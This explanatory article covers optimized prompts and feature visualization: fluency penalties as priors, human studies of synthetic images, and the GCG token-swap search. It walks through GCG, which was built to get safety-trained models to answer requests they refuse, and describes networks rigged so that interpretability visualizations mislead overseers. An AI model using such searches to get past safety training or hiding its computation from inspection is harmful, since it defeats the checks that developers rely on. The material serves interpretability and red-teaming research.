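# Readable and unreadable optimized prompts: what a fluency constraint shows about a language model's internals

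## Searching for text that maximizes a quantity inside a model

An optimized prompt is a text that a search algorithm selects because it raises a number the language model computes, called the target quantity. This quantity may be the probability of a particular answer or the activity of a single small component deeper in the network. The idea comes from feature visualization, in which researchers generate pictures that strongly activate a chosen unit in an image model. People who test or attack safety-trained language models use the same kind of search to find inputs that bring out behaviour the makers tried to remove. Interpretability researchers, who study what a network computes internally, use it to find inputs that show what a component detects.

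A search that optimizes only the target quantity usually returns gibberish, such as scraps of words from several languages, stray brackets and fragments of code. Adding a fluency constraint, meaning any penalty, filter or generation rule that favours likely text, makes the results readable. Readable results are not necessarily more informative, because the constraint normally comes from a language model too, and some of what makes a result readable may be unrelated to the component under study.

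### What a search can maximize

Papers in this literature often maximize one of five quantities: the likelihood of an output, the difference between two tokens' scores, the activation of a neuron, the activation of a latent, or the projection onto a direction in the model's internal space.

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model works on. Some are whole words and others are fragments, so "unreadable" might split into "un", "read" and "able". Given a string of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". The likelihood of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Before it produces probabilities, the model computes a raw score for each token, called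 a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is about 0.29 for "all" against "the".

The difference between a model's scores for two tokens can be used to classify text. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare its scores for "positive" and "negative". A prompt search instead fixes the tokens and varies the text. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for 12-token prompts that would make the open model Pythia-12B score "dog" as far as possible above the next most likely token. They had to reject any prompt containing "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word.

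Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. For each token, the model carries a long list of these numbers from layer to layer, called the residual stream, which has 5,120 entries in Pythia-12B. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). *Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

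Many neurons fire on inputs with even less in common than that, which led much of the field to turn to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a latent and ideally stands for one concept. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) work with latents from Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. One is active in passages about the Marvel films, another on words like "bit" and "little", and another in text that describes magnets.

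A probe direction requires labelled examples instead. The researcher collects activations from texts that contain a concept and texts that do not, then trains a simple classifier to find the direction that best separates them. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) applies this method to environmental, social and governance content. A new activation's score is its dot product with the vector of classifier weights, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes. The target direction does not have to mean anything, and Thompson and colleagues also ran their search on randomly drawn directions.

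The choice between neurons and latents is less settled than when most of the prompt-search work began. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. This affects how to read an optimized prompt, because if a unit responds to two unrelated things, the prompt that maximizes it may show only one of them, or an odd blend.

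### Why the kind of target matters

An output can become likely for many internal reasons. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for searches that edit text, includes a story in which a politician proposes a healthcare plan and economists find it either "rash" or "sound". The search could rewrite an earlier sentence to make "rash" more likely. It produced a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever headache", which made the word more likely by evoking its sense of a skin complaint. This increased the target quantity but reveals little about how the model represents hasty policy.

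Cardoso and colleagues argue that several different mechanisms can satisfy an output objective, whereas a latent objective specifies which site inside the network has to change. They conclude that a search aimed at a latent has less need for extra constraints, including fluency, to keep it on target.

Maximizing a latent seems to give the search the right target, but it doesn't determine how the model activates that latent. Two prompts can activate the same latent through different computations in the earlier layers, and Thompson and colleagues wanted future searches to return sets of such prompts. Latents also overlap. A model packs more of them into its activations than there are dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a text that activates one may slightly change others. Cardoso and colleagues expect this interference to matter most where activations are low, so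 a weak result for a latent may provide little information about its concept, even though the search targeted the right latent.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A search that prefers likely text needs a measure of how likely a whole text is, and a language model provides one. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin contrast "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" with the same words scrambled; a language model gives the ordered version a much higher probability. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. These products quickly become tiny, so it is easier to add the logarithms of the probabilities.

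The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. In the example above, "all" has a surprise of 0.82 and "your" of 1.90. The cross-entropy of a prompt is the average surprise per token, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

| Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
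|---|---|
| 3.7 | about 40 |
| 4.8 | about 121 |
| 9 | about 8,100 |

These values look high beside the figures usually reported for language models because a short text gives the model little context to predict from. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large text corpus, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A perplexity of 121 is only one standard deviation above average for text of that length. They treat anything below a cross-entropy of 6 as reasonably ordinary. Graham and colleagues accept a range from 3 to 9, chosen to match human-written text in their own setting. A cross-entropy of 9 would be almost five standard deviations above the mean for the Pile slices. The models and texts differ, so the comparison is inexact, but "fluent" can clearly cover quite different amounts of strangeness.

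Perplexity is also only a proxy for readability. On a subset of examples, Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between human fluency ratings and negative cross-entropy. But they note that very low perplexity often comes from text that repeats one word, that the measure favours generic sentences, and that the value depends on which model is used for scoring.

### The fluency term as a prior

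Write *t* for the prompt, *f(t)* for the target quantity and *H(t)* for the prompt's cross-entropy. The general objective, in the form that Thompson and colleagues use, is to find the prompt that maximizes

*L(t) = f(t) − λ H(t)*

where λ, a number of zero or more, sets the price of unlikely text. At λ = 0 the price vanishes, and the objective is that of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search by single-token swaps with no fluency constraint. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues built on it, keeps several prompts at once, each with its own λ.

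Two of their results for "dog" show the trade-off between fluency and the target. The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" puts "dog" 0.97 above the next-highest token, at a perplexity of 91. A second prompt, which starts "canine reading Bh triv" and runs on into punctuation and a bit of code, raises that margin to 4.62, at a perplexity of 18,840. The cross-entropies are 4.51 and 9.84, so the garbled prompt's margin is 3.65 higher and its cross-entropy is 5.33 higher. The more fluent prompt scores higher on the objective when λ is above roughly 0.68, and the garbled one scores higher below that. The person running the search chooses λ, so this switch doesn't reflect a change in the model.

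The objective has another form that makes the role of the language model clearer. Let *p(t)* be the probability that the scoring model assigns to the whole prompt, and let the prompt have *n* tokens. Cross-entropy is the average surprise, so *H(t) = −(1/n) ln p(t)*, and substituting this gives

*L(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) ln p(t)*

For λ above zero and prompts of a fixed length, multiplying by *n/λ* does not alter which prompt comes out on top. Neither does taking the exponential, since it preserves order. What remains is

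*p(t) × exp(n f(t) / λ)*

and the prompt that maximizes this product is the same prompt that maximizes *L(t)*. If lengths vary, the multiplier varies with them and the equivalence fails between prompts of different lengths.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The factor *p(t)* acts as a prior over texts, describing how plausible each one is before the feature is considered. The exponential acts as the likelihood, although it is not the probability of any event, and reweights the texts by how strongly they drive the feature. The same structure appears in reinforcement learning when developers train a model to earn reward while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal result of such training is the original model's distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward. *Unifying ICL,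 SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) restates this with an explicit temperature, which corresponds to λ/*n* here. However, such training aims at a whole distribution over texts, while a prompt search returns a single text, which is at best the distribution's peak and often only a local one.

The prior's influence depends heavily on λ. Thompson and colleagues used 12-token prompts and values of λ from 0.1 to 10. At λ = 10, one extra unit of the target offsets a text being 3.3 times less probable. At λ = 1 it offsets a factor of about 160,000, and at λ = 0.1 a factor of about 10⁵², so the prior hardly restrains the search.

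A readable result reflects both what raises the feature and what is probable under the language model, and the text alone doesn't show which is which. In the more fluent "dog" prompt, "startle your" may be there because it leads to "dog", or partly because it follows smoothly from "can quickly". The word "canine", probably the most telling clue, appears only in the less fluent prompts. Some of that may be luck, since Thompson and colleagues ran the search only twice per target token and such searches often get stuck. Luck is a less likely explanation for another of their findings. The model that scores fluency can be different from the model that contains the feature, and the prompts became easier for a person to understand when they used larger models for the scoring, so the extra readability in that comparison came from the prior.

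### Four meanings of "tells us more"

Graham and colleagues believe that readable optimized prompts reveal more about a model's concepts than unreadable ones. They expect fluent inputs to be "more revealing of underlying mechanisms" and to represent patterns that generalize better. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the other. "Reveal more" also has at least four senses, and a prompt can be informative in one sense and uninformative in the rest.

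It may mean that the prompt helps a person predict when the feature will fire. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an existing test for this, in which one language model reads the texts that most activate a latent and writes an explanation, and then a model uses that explanation to guess whether other texts activate it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports 95% accuracy on neurons with this kind of test, though against random text, which is an easy contrast. Grammar doesn't count in such a test, so a garbled string with "magnet" in the middle could lead a reader to the right guess as quickly as a well-formed sentence about magnets.

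Or it may mean that the prompt shows a cause. Suppose a latent fires on recipes in French, and the corpus has no other recipes and no other French. Reading the corpus cannot show whether the latent responds to recipes or to French, but a search can build a text with only one of them. Cardoso and colleagues count this among the main advantages of constructed inputs. It holds for gibberish as much as for prose, and fluent filler may even add words whose contribution someone then has to check. The search establishes that the text causes the activation, but not that the activation affects the model's behaviour. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes a similar point about probes, that being able to decode a concept from a model does not imply that the model relies on it. To test whether there is an effect on behaviour, researchers have to intervene,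 for instance by removing the direction and measuring what changes.

A search for the maximum finds extremes and can miss a feature's typical behaviour, which may involve much weaker activations. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron whose activations above 5 came almost always from phrases such as "for example", while many other kinds of prompt could take it as high as 5. They warn that the strongest prompts can mislead when they do not represent how a feature typically functions. Tigges and colleagues wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A fluency constraint keeps a search closer to ordinary text, which should help reveal ordinary behaviour but can hide rare triggers such as misspellings.

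The remaining sense is transfer, meaning that the prompt also works on models or tasks it was not optimized for. This is easy to check for output targets, because we can give any language model the same prompt and compare its answer. The question barely makes sense for latents, because a latent belongs to one sparse autoencoder trained on one model, and a second model has no matching latent to test until someone establishes a correspondence. Much of the evidence on transfer comes from attack research that targets outputs, and that evidence alone cannot show whether a readable prompt for a latent corresponds to a concept that other models share.

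## Image models: realistic pictures and what a neuron detects

The problem of readable and unreadable results first arose with image classifiers, networks that take in pixels and return a label such as "school bus". Many of the experiments use the classifier InceptionV1 and the dataset ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The target is usually a unit, which may be a single neuron or a channel (the responses of one filter at every position in the image). To find out what a unit detects, researchers can look for the photographs that activate it most. They can also build an image that activates it strongly, and a method for doing this dates from 2009.

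### From noise to recognizable pictures

The method is gradient ascent on pixels. The search starts from random noise and calculates, for every colour value in the image, how much a small increase would raise the unit's activation. It then changes all the values slightly in the direction that helps:

*x′ = x + η ∇f(x)*

Here *x* is the image, *f(x)* is the activation, ∇*f(x)* is the list of the activation's slopes with respect to each colour value, and η is the step size. The search repeats this update a few thousand times.

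Without further constraints, the optimized image is rarely a picture of anything. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare it to an optical illusion for networks, full of high-frequency patterns in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. After a long enough run, some of what the unit normally detects appears, but the patterns dominate. Layers that shrink the image by pooling or skipping positions seem to be part of the cause. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, it changes some pixels more than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard. The rest is not fully explained, but Olah and colleagues suspect a close link with adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a classifier go wrong. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so tiny coordinated changes to them can change the activation a lot.

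One way to reduce the noise is to penalize differences between adjacent pixels or blur the image slightly at every step, but both also suppress real edges. Another is to transform the image randomly before each step. Olah and colleagues moved it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect under these changes, but a dog's ear remains recognizable. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also uses random transformations because plain optimization still produces high-frequency artifacts.

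A learned image generator is a much stronger constraint. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a network that turns a list of numbers, called the code, into something close to an ImageNet photograph. The search changed the code instead of the pixels, passing the gradient back through the classifier and then the generator. It could therefore return only images the generator could produce, and many of them looked almost real.

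Whether optimized images are recognizable also depends on the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that maximizing a feature by plain gradient ascent, with no penalty or generator, produces recognizable images in networks trained to withstand adversarial changes. The same concepts appeared in the test photographs that most activated each feature. Unreadable results from a standard network may therefore reflect that network's real sensitivity to patterns that people cannot interpret.

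### What the prior contributes

Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum from weak to strong regularization. With weak regularization, the search can separate what causes an activation from what only accompanies the cause, but its results are less connected to the images the network processes in use. Strong regularization gives realistic images "at risk of misleading correlations". The strong extreme is a search through real photographs, and a search with a good enough generator comes close to that. With a learned generator, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the prior.

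Nguyen and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from a photograph of a lawn mower on grass whether a neuron responds to the mower, the grass or both. They argue that if an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. But their generator was also trained on ImageNet, where it could have learned the same association between mowers and grass.

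They tested how much the generator contributed to the pictures by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes plus 1,000 altered ones. The altered images were cut into quarters and randomly reassembled for one classifier, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly coloured or blurred, as they should if they reflected the classifier. This is good evidence that the generator does not simply impose normal-looking objects on every neuron. It is weaker evidence about the grass, because the alterations were large and affected whole images, and a generator could fill in a plausible background while showing a scrambled object.

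Even without a generator, a recognizable picture can suggest the wrong concept. Olah and colleagues show a unit whose optimized picture seems to depict the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. They then optimized several pictures at once, with a term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which made fur texture a better description of what the unit detects. The dataset examples supported this description, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

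A higher activation also does not make a picture easier to recognize. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between activation and recognizability. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applies the method to a model of brain responses, reports a similar result for a region that responds to faces. Repeated searches all produced face-like images, but the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face.

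### What people can predict from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these images help people predict when a unit will fire, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it weakly. They were then asked which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly. The reference images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or natural photographs from ImageNet.

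The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. With natural references, they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, with 72% correct for synthetic references and 91% for natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations gave only a small, non-significant improvement.

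One could object that natural references have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how a network treats natural inputs. That seems right for prediction, but synthetic images might help more with unusual inputs. The test photographs came from the extremes of each channel's activation range, which made the choices easier than most real ones. The synthetic images already had some regularization, so the experiment compares moderately readable images with real ones. It did not include raw noise or the output of a learned generator.

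*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images help people understand what causes a unit to activate, which advocates could still claim is the images' main strength. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. The participants, 323 crowdworkers and two experts, had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more, which requires some idea of which part of the photograph mattered.

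| Test | Synthetic references | Natural references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Second experiment, same kind of references | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Second experiment, one strong image | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

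Guessing would give 50% in every row. In the test with covered photographs, participants shown synthetic images scored no higher than those shown natural images, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything but the key patch blurred. Participants with no reference images scored 60%. Two simple rules that ignore the references, such as choosing the copy whose main object remains visible, reached 63%. The two experts, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

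This is fairly strong evidence that synthetic images don't give people a special understanding of causes, at least for this method. But the patches were 90 pixels on each side, large enough to cover both a dog's eye and the surrounding fur, so the experiment couldn't test the fine distinctions for which Olah and colleagues recommend optimization.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared several vision models in further human experiments and found that larger models, larger datasets and newer designs did not make the networks easier to interpret.

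### When a picture has nothing to do with normal behaviour

All of this assumes that the image reflects what the unit does on ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks where this assumption fails. In one, they added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualizations in progress with 99.49% accuracy. Depending on the classifier's output, a unit passes on the response of a feather detector for photographs or a donut detector during visualization, so the visualization shows donuts. Doing this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

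Their other method works without such a classifier because visualizations usually drive a unit far above any activation that photographs produce. They added components that stay at zero within the natural range and dominate beyond it. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) does something similar through training, changing what the search finds for one feature while largely preserving the network's other activations.

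These manipulations require access to the network, so on their own they are weak evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked an ordinary InceptionV1, comparing the activations that a visualization of a class produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a visualization made for "cat" was processed about as differently from cat photographs as photographs of pizza were. The similarity rose only in later layers.

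This matters for readability because the test used images from Olah and colleagues' regularized method. A person may recognize a cat in such an image, and the network may give the right answer, even though the computation in between has little in common with the usual one. The test covers one visualization method and the output units of one network. Some difference in the early layers is harmless because they respond to edges and textures, but the low similarity continued into layers that respond to parts of objects.

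Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them is not enough to guarantee predicting its response to a new input better than a guess halfway between the two values. The proof extends to much simpler functions, including convex ones. But it concerns guarantees across a whole class of functions, and trained units may be far more regular than the worst case, since Borowski's participants predicted well above chance from synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside dataset examples.

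### Staying closer to real images

Several later methods respond to these problems by making images that are closer to real ones. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph instead of noise and strengthens whatever the feature responds to in it. It reports that the network processes the resulting images along a natural pathway, a property that Geirhos and colleagues found missing.

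*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the distribution of activations it produces inside the network matches the one produced by real reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.9% of the class pictures VITAL made for it, but only 21% of those made by the older method of Olah and colleagues. A separate model, CLIP, recognized 67% of the VITAL pictures and 7% of the older ones. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the VITAL pictures were also closer to the correct class. The participants' ratings for inner neurons deserve less weight, because they judged how well a picture matched the image crops that most activate a neuron, and VITAL builds its pictures from the statistics of such crops.

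In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original goal. They take the product derived above for prompts, a prior multiplied by the exponential of the feature's activation, and apply it to images. Their prior is a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They draw samples from the product instead of looking for its peak because, they argue, the peak can be very unlike a typical sample in a space with so many dimensions.

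They compared methods on 100 randomly chosen features of the vision model DINOv3, tuning the methods to reach similar activations. Four people rated the clarity of each set of images from 1 to 4 without knowing which method had made it. The new method averaged 2.92, while MACO, an earlier method with a much weaker prior, averaged 1.92. MACO, described in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), fixes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image, so the search can change only how the frequencies line up.

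The activations were similar, so the images became clearer with little loss in the target quantity. But the raters judged whether each set had a clear common meaning, and nobody tested whether their descriptions predicted the feature's response to new photographs. A diffusion model could make a set of images look coherent without making the explanation more accurate. Zhou and colleagues warn that a prior over natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model.

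### From pixels to tokens

The human experiments can be adapted to text fairly directly. Researchers should compare an optimized prompt with the passages that most activate the same latent, and have readers predict the latent's responses to new text instead of rating how clear the prompt seems. Comparing activations layer by layer is also useful for text, because it can show whether a readable prompt activates a latent through the same computation as ordinary text. The limit on what a maximum can reveal applies to text as well.

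The regularizers transfer less well to text. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels leaves its content intact, but no change to a sentence is equally harmless, and neighbouring tokens in good prose need not resemble each other. Learned priors do have a close counterpart in language models, which can also assign a probability to text. Their cross-entropy can therefore measure how much fluency a search loses for each gain in activation. Nguyen and colleagues' generator cannot assign a probability to an image, so it provides no equivalent measure of lost realism.

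A person can interpret almost nothing in an image of high-frequency noise, but a garbled prompt may still contain a whole readable word, such as "canine" in the search for "dog".

Searching for text differs from searching for images mainly because tokens, unlike pixels, don't vary continuously. A colour value can rise by a hundredth, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change quite well. No token lies a hundredth of the way from "dog" to "cat", so a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that corresponds to no text. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) worked around this with Gumbel-softmax, which lets a search adjust weighted mixtures of tokens continuously. The short phrases it found activated their target neurons more strongly than those from a simple corpus search. A search over actual tokens has to replace them whole, and the gradient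 then only roughly indicates which replacements are worth trying.

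## GCG: search without a fluency constraint

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, which searches by swapping single tokens, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used it to make safety-trained models answer requests they normally refuse. The algorithm needs only a score to increase, so it also works on harmless targets.

### How the search works

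Suppose the target quantity is the probability that a model continues a text *t* with "dog", and the search can choose all 20 tokens of *t*. The logarithm of this probability, *f(t) = ln p(dog | t)*, is convenient to work with.

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and normally looks up the embeddings of the tokens it receives. GCG gets the same embedding for each token by multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings. This vector has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token present and a 0 for each of the others. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a slope, so the gradient can show how *f* would respond if the entry for "puppy" rose slightly above 0. One backward pass through the model calculates this for every vocabulary token at every position.

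Replacing token *a* with token *b* at position *i* lowers the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed constant along the way, *f* would change by

*f(t′) − f(t) ≈ g(i, b) − g(i, a)*

where *g(i, v)* is the slope for token *v* at position *i*. The term *g(i, a)* is the same for every replacement at that position, so the search can rank replacements by *g(i, b)* alone. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, it goes as follows:

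1. Start from arbitrary text, often a row of exclamation marks.
2. Compute the gradient and shortlist the 256 highest-ranked tokens for each of the 20 positions.
3. Make 512 copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a random position and put in a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and keep the one with the highest *f*.
5. Return to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing each one once would take 2.5 times as many model runs as the entire search. The shortlists reduce the number to 5,120, and each round tests at most a tenth of those. The search uses the gradient only to propose candidates, then chooses between them by the model's actual output. In the published algorithm, the best copy replaces the current prompt even if it scores lower, so *f* can fall from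 one round to the next.

Before GCG, *HotFlip* (2017) used the one-hot gradient to find single-character changes that fool a text classifier. *AutoPrompt* (2020) used gradients to find trigger tokens that get a model to do ordinary tasks, such as judging sentiment or retrieving facts. AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position per round, whereas GCG spreads its tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change, but found that it helped a great deal for the same number of tests.

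Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ran a harmless search of this kind. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from the text collection Wikitext and looked for a short string to put before each one that would make the actual next word the model's top prediction. They used a simpler method for strings of up to three tokens and GCG for strings of four to ten. They succeeded for over 97% of passages in each of the three models they tested, though some of that success did not depend on the added strings, since a language model often ranks the actual next word first without any help.

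Bhargava and colleagues sampled target words evenly across the full range from most to least likely. For 46% of them, a string of at most ten tokens made the word the top prediction of the open model Falcon-7B. Some of the least likely words needed four tokens or fewer. Among the words the search could reach, the original rank was a poor predictor of how long the string had to be. Because a few freely chosen tokens can do this for almost half of all words, the success of an optimized prompt is weak evidence that its text is about the target.

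### Why the results are unreadable

Cardoso and colleagues attribute GCG's gibberish to the lack of any constraint on which tokens can follow each other. Far more of the possible texts are gibberish than readable, so a search without that constraint is much more likely to produce gibberish.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, strings of 20 tokens. A string with a perplexity of 40, about average for short passages of ordinary text, has a probability of 40⁻²⁰. The probabilities of all the strings add up to 1, so at most 40²⁰ of them (about 10³²) can be that likely, or about one in 10⁵⁸. Under a much looser standard, a cross-entropy of 9 or less, the limit is about one in 10¹². A typical run tries 500 × 512 = 256,000 strings.

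GCG searches for higher values of the target rather than drawing strings at random, so it could end up at readable text if readable text were much better at raising the target. But the advantage would have to be enormous. Even if a readable string were a billion times as likely as an unreadable one to reach a given value, unreadable solutions would still outnumber readable ones by about 10⁴⁹ to one.

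The count also leaves out how the search moves. It starts from random tokens or a row of exclamation marks, and nothing in the objective rewards it for moving toward fluent text. It also changes one token at a time. If a phrase raises the target only when all its words are in place, adding just one of them brings no improvement, while an isolated token that helps a little on its own can be selected immediately. Over hundreds of rounds, this favours a collection of separately useful fragments.

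GCG's strings also seem to contain more rare tokens than ordinary prompts do. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used GCG to find strings that a model continues in much the same way as a given ordinary prompt. In the two models whose training text they could inspect, the optimized strings used more tokens that were rare in that text and used the vocabulary more evenly. On a scale where 1 means every token appears equally often, the strings for the open model Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93, against 0.80 for the ordinary prompts. For a small model trained on children's stories, the scores were 0.90 and 0.71.

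Melamed and colleagues suggest that models learn less about rare tokens, so these tokens may give a stronger signal during the search. Some of the effect may also arise because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will mostly pick them.

When Melamed and colleagues removed the tokens of a gibberish string one at a time, they found that a single token usually had an outsized effect on the model's output and most of the others had hardly any. Ordinary prompts showed a similar pattern, but a reader can at least see what their minor words are for. In a string from GCG, a reader can't tell a token that matters from one that remained only because it did no harm.

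### How well the gradient guides the search

The formula for ranking swaps is exact only if the slopes stay constant over a whole swap. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a study of attacks on defended models, criticizes GCG for using local information to guess the value at a distant point. It compared searches with and without the gradient's guidance and found that they made nearly the same progress on average.

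Cardoso and colleagues tested the gradient on 50 latents from across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. GCG had already optimized six prompts for each latent. They took the most and least successful of the six and went back through the recorded intermediate prompts to generate new swaps. They drew 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and another 64 from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, without using the gradient. They then recorded which swaps raised the latent's activation and where the gradient had ranked them.

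Low-ranked token swaps on the gradient's shortlist were almost as likely to help as high-ranked ones. But the largest gains clustered at the top, so the highest-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

The gradient can still be useful despite the even spread, because that comparison covered only shortlisted tokens. Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens uniformly from the entire vocabulary, and the better-ranked regions then contained more improvements. Among swaps from the model's own predictions, improvements were concentrated at both ends of the ranking. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient systematically ranked too low. The gradient also favoured certain common tokens more than chance would predict, which fits poorly with the idea that it pulls the search towards rare ones.

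So the gradient can roughly separate promising parts of the vocabulary from unpromising ones, and it occasionally identifies an exceptionally good swap, but it ranks the shortlisted tokens poorly. Much of GCG's success probably comes from testing hundreds of candidates on the model in every round.

This makes the outcome of any one run depend partly on chance. On 50 latents chosen to include many difficult ones, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting texts. Runs from the same text reached quite different activations, with a median range of 20% of the latent's highest activation in the dataset. Starting from fluent text generated by the model gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. But they used only one text of each kind, chosen because one had done best and the other worst in an earlier test, so this is weak evidence that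 a fluent start helps in general.

Unreadable prompts vary between runs, which is a reason not to read much into the particular tokens of any one prompt. A fragment that appears in several independent runs is a better clue.

### What unreadable prompts do inside a model

In 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, Melamed and colleagues compared the activations for their optimized strings with those for the ordinary prompts that the strings imitate. At each layer, a simple classifier could tell the two apart with high accuracy from a few activations at the last token. The same kind of classifier did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from randomly generated ones, so it was apparently not just detecting gibberish.

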